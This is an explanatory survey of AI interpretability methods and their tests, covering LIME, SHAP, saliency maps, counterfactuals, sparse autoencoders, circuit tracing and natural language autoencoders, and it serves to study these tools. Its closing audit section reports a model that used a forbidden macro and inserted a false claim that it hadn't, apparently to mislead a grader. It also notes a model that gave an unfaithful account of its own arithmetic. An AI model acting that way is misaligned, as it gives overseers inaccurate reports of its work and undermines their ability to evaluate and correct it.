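Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want a readable model in order to do something else, such as justify a decision or prevent discrimination, and that they can often do this by other means. A bank can check for discrimination by comparing refusal rates for similar applicants from different groups, without examining how the model works. Krishnan also doubts that a causal account of a network would justify its output. In a summary of the paper with the same title, Pedeferri (2021) compares such an account to asking people for their reasons and being told how their neurons fired.

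The asthma case challenges this position because the usual check, testing the model on records kept out of training, would have missed the error. Those records came from the same hospitals, so a model that rated asthma patients as low risk would have scored better for doing so. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have exposed the problem, but it would have endangered the asthma patients the model sent home.

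Defenders of black boxes can answer that the model was right about a different question, who dies under usual care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts part of this, saying that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. Developers could have foreseen the error without reading any model if they had asked how treatment had affected the outcomes. But they would have had to think of every affected group in advance, whereas in the additive model they could see the suspicious groups one by one. Trials measure how often a system is wrong, which is a sound basis for deciding whether to use it, but they don't show why it failed a particular patient.

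Hatherley and colleagues take a middle position, defending imperfect explanations as useful aids. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw maps of the image areas that had influenced the system. They recommend supplementing such explanations with information about the training data, the design decisions and the system's known weaknesses, the kind of material good documentation contains.

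### Images, speech and language

Rule lists and additive models work well on inputs that mean something on their own, such as age or debt, but a single pixel or a fraction of a second of sound means almost nothing by itself. For images, Rudin proposes prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network computes its decision as a weighted sum of these similarities, and prototype networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can see which parts it matched without knowing why it treats them as alike.

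For speech recognition and general-purpose language, no fully readable model performs nearly as well as black-box models. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "one cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree," and proposes combining a language model with a readable one. For a benefits claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and employment from the documents, and a readable probability model would use them to work out whether the person is eligible. The extraction would remain opaque, and Leonelli regards it as the most uncertain part of the design.

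Another approach is to make the language model itself easier to read. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) describes small language models that OpenAI researchers trained while forcing most of the weights to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remained, which they call a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. When they deleted only the circuit, performance collapsed, which is good evidence that the model used it.

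Later work supports the approach. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can state the individual meaning of a substantial fraction of the remaining weights, which is not true of ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that limits how many neurons can be active at once, so that most neurons stand for a single thing. This limit makes the model's predictions worse, but moderately widening the network can make up for this.

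The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that greater sparsity generally reduces performance, that training weight-sparse models takes much more computing power, and that they become hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Mistral Large 4 has more than ten thousand times as many. The OpenAI researchers describe their project as "a very ambitious bet" in a post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

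Researchers have also tried to connect sparse models to existing ones by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the internal signals of each into those of the other. This might let people study a black box without replacing it. Rudin's objection would then apply again, because the sparse model would serve as an explanation of a different model, and that explanation could be inaccurate.

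## Tests of tools that trace a decision to its inputs

Many AI systems, including those for speech and language, remain black boxes, so people who want reasons for a decision usually use tools that link it to the inputs. The best known are LIME, Shapley values, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. Each does a different calculation, and the loan network is small enough to show what each one measures.

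### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works on any model because it only needs the model's outputs for inputs it chooses. Suppose a model has classified a text as "atheism". LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, using only a few of the words, perhaps ten, and giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The explanation consists of those words and their coefficients in the linear model. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

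LIME would explain the refusal of the applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 by inventing similar applicants. If they differ from her by no more than half a unit in income and in debt, the network scores all of them by exactly 3.5 x income - 5 x debt, and LIME can recover both slopes. If they vary more widely, some of them fall where one of the hidden units is zero and the slopes are different. LIME then reports a blend of the slopes that may not describe her case well. Whoever sets how widely the invented applicants vary therefore partly determines the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty involved in fitting a LIME explanation.

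An explanation is also limited by the parts into which the tool divides the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of image patches can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

To check LIME against known answers, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable models that used at most ten words for any one text. LIME found more than 90% of the words these models relied on. The result is good, but the test was easy, because a tool that fits simple models should do well on models that are already simple.

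### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its inputs and called the method SHAP. SHAP starts from a reference case and switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, measuring how much the score changes at each step. Because these changes can depend on the order of switching, it averages each input's changes over all orders.

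The refused applicant scores -1. Suppose the bank compares her with a customer who has an income of 5 and a debt of 2, scores 6 and gets the loan.

| Order of switching | Score at each step | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 6, 4, -1 | -2 | -5 |
| Debt, then income | 6, 2.5, -1 | -3.5 | -3.5 |
| Average | | -2.75 | -4.25 |

The two averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to -7, the whole gap between the customers. The general formula is:

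```
value of input i =
  sum over S of  |S|! (M - |S| - 1)! / M!  x  [ f(S with i) - f(S) ]
```

M is the number of inputs. S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. f(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have their reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two inputs.

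Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from the inputs, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output minus the base value, an input missing from the case is assigned zero, and the contribution assigned to an input never falls when the model changes so that the input adds more to the output. The proof doesn't establish which reference to use.

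Suppose the bank instead compares the same applicant with a customer who has an income of 2 and a debt of 1, scores 2 and also gets the loan. If income switches first, it raises the score from 2 to 6, and debt then lowers it to -1. If debt switches first, it lowers the score to -6, and income then raises it to -1. On average, income contributes +4.5 and debt -7.5. The network and the refusal are the same as before, and both calculations are correct, but her income is now a reason for the loan rather than against it, because she earns less than the first customer and more than the second. She cannot interpret the contributions without knowing which customer she was compared with.

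SHAP software normally compares a case with an average over many others. If these two customers made up the whole comparison group, income would get a score of +0.875 and look nearly irrelevant, although it had a substantial effect in both comparisons.

The calculation also requires the network to score people who may not exist. One step above used an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 3. If nobody in the training data had a debt of 150% of income, the network's score of -6 is unreliable, yet it affects the explanation of an ordinary refusal. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP accounts for which inputs go together, but many practical versions assume for convenience that inputs are independent. They also rely on sampling, because there are usually too many combinations to try them all.

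### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that affected a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a score, such as the one for "bird", would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The map displays this value for every pixel.

Raw gradients often look noisy, so researchers have invented many variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference image to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network from the output and discards negative signals. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network to produce a coarser map of regions.

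Several of these methods also work on tables of data. Applied to the loan applicant's refusal, they give these results:

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +3.5 | -5 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | +14 | -15 |
| Integrated Gradients, compared with income 5, debt 2 | -3 | -4 |
| Shapley values, compared with income 5, debt 2 | -2.75 | -4.25 |
| Shapley values, compared with income 2, debt 1 | +4.5 | -7.5 |

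All of these rows are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to the customer's own figures, while the other rows divide up the difference between her result and some reference. A customer who received only "income: -3" could not tell which of these calculations produced it.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts would have to differ for a decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one to everybody affected by an automated decision. In their example, a bank tells someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 that she would have got it with £45,000. The explanation attributes the result to the values of certain variables and gives other values that would have changed it if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change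 is as small as possible. A computer finds the explanation by searching for an input close to the original that gives the desired result.

The refused applicant could have got the loan either with a debt of 2.8 or with an income of 4.3. Which change is smaller depends on how one compares a euro of debt with a euro of income, and on which of the two she can alter. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that giving several counterfactuals is often more helpful.

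Leonelli objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. The objection doesn't apply to a counterfactual, which the bank can check on the model itself. But a counterfactual covers only the change it describes, so the applicant can't learn from it whether another fact, such as her postcode in a larger model, also counted against her.

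### Tools that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 of them had often seen two tools give conflicting explanations for the same prediction. They minded when the tools ranked different inputs highest or gave the same input opposite signs, but they didn't expect the numbers to match.

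Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news by topic, they looked at the eleven words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.001.

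In an online study, researchers and data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. One of the earlier interviewees had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and thought only the first would make the prediction trustworthy. Choosing the explanation that matches expectations is risky, because a strange explanation may be the first sign of a flaw, as the strange rule about asthma was in the pneumonia project.

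*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree about them. People would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two tools can agree and both be misleading. To find out which tools are reliable, researchers need tests in which they know something about the right answer.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

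*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that does not require knowing what the correct map looks like. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys its ability to recognise anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. The researchers randomised image networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after.

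Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the researchers randomized the network. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, so a viewer might still have accepted the map as an explanation.

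In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so the networks could only memorise which label went with which image. The networks got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Such maps look convincing because they show the object, which is in the picture regardless of how the network uses it.

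*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images. If a picture shows one object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right one and passed the check. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the check on its own model and scans. Passing would show only that the map depends on what the network learned, not that the map is faithful.

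### Planted shortcuts

A more demanding test is to build a flaw into a model and see whether the tools expose it. Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 photographs to train a model to tell wolves from huskies. There was snow behind every wolf and behind none of the huskies. The model in effect learned to detect snow, which is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. The researchers showed ten of the model's decisions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course.

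| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

LIME also exposed a flaw that nobody had planted in a model that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The model classified 94% of the posts kept out of training correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the headers, such as "Posting". On websites about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the posts (89%) but more accurate on the websites (69%). After reading explanations of how the models classified a few posts, online workers with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the version that did better on the websites, even though the other had higher test accuracy.

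Snow and stray header words are easy to recognise once a tool highlights them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They trained networks to judge children's stage of development from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every image of a child before puberty. In other versions, they replaced the tag with a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background. They ran similar tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

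To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the class linked with the cue. They called a network flawed if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue they tried.

When an image contained the tag, the saliency maps of flawed networks highlighted it. But the maps of normal networks, which did not use the tag, often highlighted it too, so a careful user would have wrongly suspected the normal networks. No method reliably revealed the blur. When the researchers looked only at ordinary images, as an engineer who had never thought of hospital tags would, the maps gave no clear sign of a flaw.

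Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating of the flawed model was 4 without explanations and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made these people more doubtful of the model but did not lead them to reject it. Among people who had been warned, only the group given results from TCAV rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes.

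*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, using a different measure to argue that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. But a computer may measure a difference between two sets of explanations that nobody would notice by eye.

The researchers knew which networks were flawed because they had added the tag to other images and seen the networks' answers change. Developers can run the same experiment on any model, and its result is far easier to interpret than a heat map, but they first have to think of a feature to test.

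### Shortcuts and a mystery in X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such models relied on shortcuts and failed in new hospitals. Developers had often taken the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and the others from elsewhere, so anything that differed between the collections predicted the label. Saliency maps highlighted features such as the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers also trained generative networks to make X-rays from one group resemble those from the other, to see which details changed.

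Here researchers used explanation tools to find a serious flaw in models that people hoped to use. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and shortcut learning was a major reason. DeGrave and colleagues write that testing a model on data from another hospital is not a sufficient safeguard, because the same shortcut may work there too.

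Other researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness. If one of these networks can separate the COVID images in a dataset from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Sharpness is much like the blur that saliency maps failed to reveal in the planted tests, so this approach can find a kind of shortcut that those maps missed. Someone still has to decide which properties to test.

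Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models that predicted patients' recorded race from X-rays with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, but they could not identify what the models were using. They tested the likely explanations one at a time. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance, and the patients' diseases gave 0.61. The models could still predict race when the researchers restricted them to particular parts of the body or filtered out much of the images' detail.

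A model trained to find disease might use the same information without any doctor being able to tell, and then work less well for one group of patients. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* offers a partial explanation for another kind of scan, ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately from these videos, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, apparently through known confounders, which are other characteristics more common in one group than another. This doesn't explain the X-ray result, where the obvious confounders were much too weak.

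A heat map can reveal a cue like the letters on the COVID X-rays, which were in a definite place and obviously had nothing to do with a lung infection. If the signal for race is spread across the image, or is something people have no name for, an accurate map could still leave them puzzled.

### Clinicians and flawed advice

Doctors have to notice a flaw while they are thinking about a patient, whereas the students who studied the snow photographs had time and knew they were being tested. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the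 AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the X-rays.

| | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI, no explanation | -11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | -9.1 points |

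The biased models greatly reduced the clinicians' accuracy, and the heat maps clearly didn't restore it. Accuracy was only 2.3 points higher with the maps (calculated from unrounded figures), and the difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from -2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat or not at all. The clinicians worked on written cases. Using a model for months might make them better at spotting its errors, but they had no chance to do so.

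These results fit the experiment with radiologists that Hatherley and colleagues cite, in which heat maps improved the detection of lung lesions. An explanation can make usually correct advice more useful without protecting people from systematically wrong advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends attribution methods for the narrower purpose of helping developers with debugging and initial audits, and describes them as insufficient on their own for finding out what the model computed. A developer who finds a suspicious patch on a map can alter that patch in hundreds of images and see what happens, which a doctor with one patient usually can't do.

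### Explanation cards

Some failures occur because readers draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also supply a card stating what people may and may not conclude from it. The idea is based on datasheets and model cards, but each explanation card covers a single explanation.

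Günther and colleagues first give the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have got her a loan. She plans to save the rest over two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also work and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns a little more. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false even if the bank's statement, called a counterfactual, is correct. They prove that a counterfactual carries no information, in a precise mathematical sense, unless it holds throughout some region around the applicant or around the suggested change.

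The card describes that region. For a simple model trained on German credit data, the card's advice is to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. According to the card, any larger sum would also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a new job or more dependants may change the outcome. For the applicant with an income of 4, a card could list "a debt of 2.8" and add that any smaller debt would also work, provided her income doesn't fall. If her income fell to 3.9, the network would refuse her again.

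For SHAP, the example is a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of -0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and near zero for patients of about 53, so the doctor might conclude that the model would rate this patient as higher risk if he were older. But changing his age can also change the SHAP values of his other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. In one example, the SHAP value for age rises with age while the patient's predicted risk falls. To make the card, software takes the 50 most similar patients, changes their ages and plots the largest and smallest effects on the prediction. If the two lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP values as the effect of growing older.

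Companies might also use such cards to meet the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. The cards make the supplier responsible for checking how the model behaves near each case, which is sensible because only the supplier can run it at will. But Günther and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether people who receive a card make fewer mistakes. They do cite an earlier study in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they described a region instead of a single point. A card also can't reveal the influence of a planted tag or a hospital's lettering unless its author thought to vary it. And if the model behaves erratically, an honest supplier may have to warn the applicant that the card's advice holds only if almost nothing else about her changes.

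## Laboratory studies of what happens inside a neural network

An explanation card describes how a model behaves near one case, without examining the computation inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what quantities a network computes on the way to its output, what those quantities stand for and how they combine. For the refused loan applicant, this would show what computation the model ran. Most of this research is on language models, whose computations are far too long to write out in three lines.

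### More features than neurons

A neuron holds a single number, like h1 in the loan network. The obvious way to study one is to collect the inputs that give it a high value and see what they have in common. This method sometimes works, and early studies found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But it fails for the many neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

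The leading explanation is superposition. On this view, a network stores more internal features than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as a topic, and the network fits in extra features by letting their patterns overlap. Suppose two neurons have to keep track of three topics:

| Topic of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 |
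| Tax | -0.5 | 0.87 |
| Wine | -0.5 | -0.87 |

A later part of the network measures how much a text is about tax by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the tax row and adding the results. For a text about tax, this gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The same calculation with the other two rows gives about -0.5 for chess and for wine, and a max(0, ...) step turns both into zero. So the network can correctly identify any one of the three topics from two neurons. Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see -0.5 for both tax and wine, and would wonder what the two topics had in common.

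The scheme fails when topics occur together. An article on wine duty puts the neurons at -1 and 0, and the readings for tax and wine are both 0.5, half of what they should be. A text about all three topics puts both neurons at zero, so none of the topics can be detected. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time. A network with thousands of neurons also has far more room for features, because a huge number of patterns can be almost independent of one another.

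*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey by Fazl Barez and colleagues, treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons can come to respond to several features even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so such neurons alone don't prove superposition. There is also evidence that some features are not simple patterns like those in the table, whose strength one can calculate by multiplying and adding.

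### Sparse autoencoders

In the example, the table of patterns is known. In a real model, researchers have only the neurons' values and must work out the patterns. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that they train on recordings of activity from one place in the model. It turns each recording into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the recording by adding up the patterns of the active features. Training lowers this sum:

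```
loss = squared error of the rebuilt recording
       + penalty rate x sum of the feature strengths
```

The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. Some versions drop the second part and keep only the strongest features for each recording, commonly between 32 and 150. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts in which it is most active, and another language model often suggests the label. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights, and they have since extracted millions of features.

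The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn features that the model doesn't have. The autoencoder can rebuild the recording of the article on wine duty using tax at strength 1 and wine at strength 1, a total of 2. If it instead learns a fourth pattern with values -1 and 0, it can rebuild the same recording with a total strength of 1. So if wine duty comes up often, training favours a combined "tax and wine" feature, even though the model stores the two separately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists such composite features among the characteristic failures of the method.

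A feature's label is therefore a guess until someone changes the feature and observes the output. The survey recommends three checks: whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether switching on only that feature produces the behaviour, and whether the change leaves everything else unchanged.

### Tracing a circuit

Explaining a decision requires knowing how a model's active features lead to one another, as well as which features are active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for mapping these connections. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

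Such a model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one word to another, and the layers between them, which contain the neurons, process the information at each word. The researchers trained a substitute for the neuron layers, made up of 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time. For each prompt they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added a correction wherever the substitute got the numbers wrong, so that the final output was exactly the same. With those parts held fixed, the features affect each other by simple addition:

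```
effect of A on B = strength of A x weight of the path from A to B
```

The sum of all such effects on B determines how active B is. Software can then work backwards from the output word and draw each effect as an arrow in a diagram called an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software deletes the weak ones, and the researchers group features with related meanings by hand.

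For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had partly memorised the pair.

A substitute may give the right output but work differently from the original, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because it shows that the original model's answer depended on which state those features stood for.

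Lindsey and colleagues also tested a medical case, which is closer to the kind of decision people ask about. They described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model proposed visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, and their strongest inputs came from the pregnancy, then the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead proposed loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder whose features had also been active from the start. This was a textbook case, and the researchers warn against relying on such models for medical questions without an expert.

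### How the model added 36 and 59

The best-known result from these papers concerns a sum. Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95. The graph contains separate paths that work on the problem at the same time:

```
rough size:   near 36 + near 60       ->  near 92
last digit:   ends in 6 + ends in 9   ->  ends in 5
together:     95
```

The first path is imprecise, but it only has to be close enough to pick out the right number ending in 5. A third path, of intermediate precision, narrows the range further. The last digit comes from a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table.

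Ameisen and colleagues tested these paths by interfering with them. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The size was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. If so, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results support the separation between size and last digit, but not the idea that the model doubles the remaining digit.

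The same table entry was also active outside explicit arithmetic problems, in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. When they traced how the model had computed the answer in that conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before and no sign of the schoolbook method. They attribute this to the model having learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, but having learned to add through a separate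 process that nobody designed. The model's description justifies the answer, since anyone can use it to confirm that 95 is right, but it is not a faithful explanation of how the model got there.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Someone investigating a wrong decision would probably succeed less often, because they can't choose the prompt, and it will usually be longer and messier than a question about Dallas.

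One large gap is attention. The method copies the model's attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended and offered three dates. In the graph, the answer "B" comes mainly from a feature for text that follows the label "(B)", which doesn't explain why the model picked that option. They had to look outside the graph to find features that mark the correct answer and play a crucial role in the choice. The graph therefore omits the most interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct.

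The corrections also leave part of the computation unexplained. They appear in the graph as "error nodes", which affect other features but have no inputs and no meaning that anyone can read. When the researchers scrambled the letters in a request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features. If a model invents an answer because a "can't answer" feature was switched off, the graph won't show that feature, and researchers will miss the cause unless they already suspect it.

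Without the corrections, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original in only about half of a varied set of test cases. But when the researchers removed features from the original model one at a time, the effects on other features broadly matched the graphs, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are a good source of hypotheses, which still need testing. Anthropic writes in its post on the two papers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, that its researchers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

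### Turning activity into words

Reading a graph takes training, and getting a clear picture usually takes one to two hours, even when the method works. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announces a newer tool that produces ordinary prose, and says the outputs of the earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how the new tool works and what they found with it in Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than Haiku 3.5.

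A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives the numbers recorded at one word and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second estimates the numbers from those paragraphs alone. The researchers train the first copy by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is how close the second copy's estimate is to the original numbers. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average and 1 means perfect reproduction, the pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

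This training doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The second copy did only slightly worse, so it was apparently using the ordinary meaning of the words.

The texts contain many false statements. When the model was reading a passage about Korean history, the tool identified the right dynasty but mentioned a chronicle that the passage never named. Statements about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, and a statement that appeared at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, so longer training is unlikely to lower it. All of these findings come from checking statements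 against the passage, and there is no comparable way to check a statement about what the model was "thinking".

Experiments give some indirect support. Earlier work had found that Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before starting a line of verse, and the tool's text suggested that Opus 4.6 had chosen "rabbit" in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. The line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time and some of the verses were garbled.

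### Results from audits in 2026

Anthropic used the tool while testing Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to solve a sum using a calculator program that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The tool's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the program and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that an "ends in 91" feature was already active while the model read the question, and that this feature outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the program. This is one of the most convincing cases so far because two quite different methods agreed about the same decision.

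In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's texts referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages, often before anything in the question could have suggested it. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Without access to the data, they could not have confirmed the guess.

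The tool helped explain a case of apparent cheating by the more advanced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts, but it used one and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. According to the tool's text, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, but the model's visible output never mentioned a grader.

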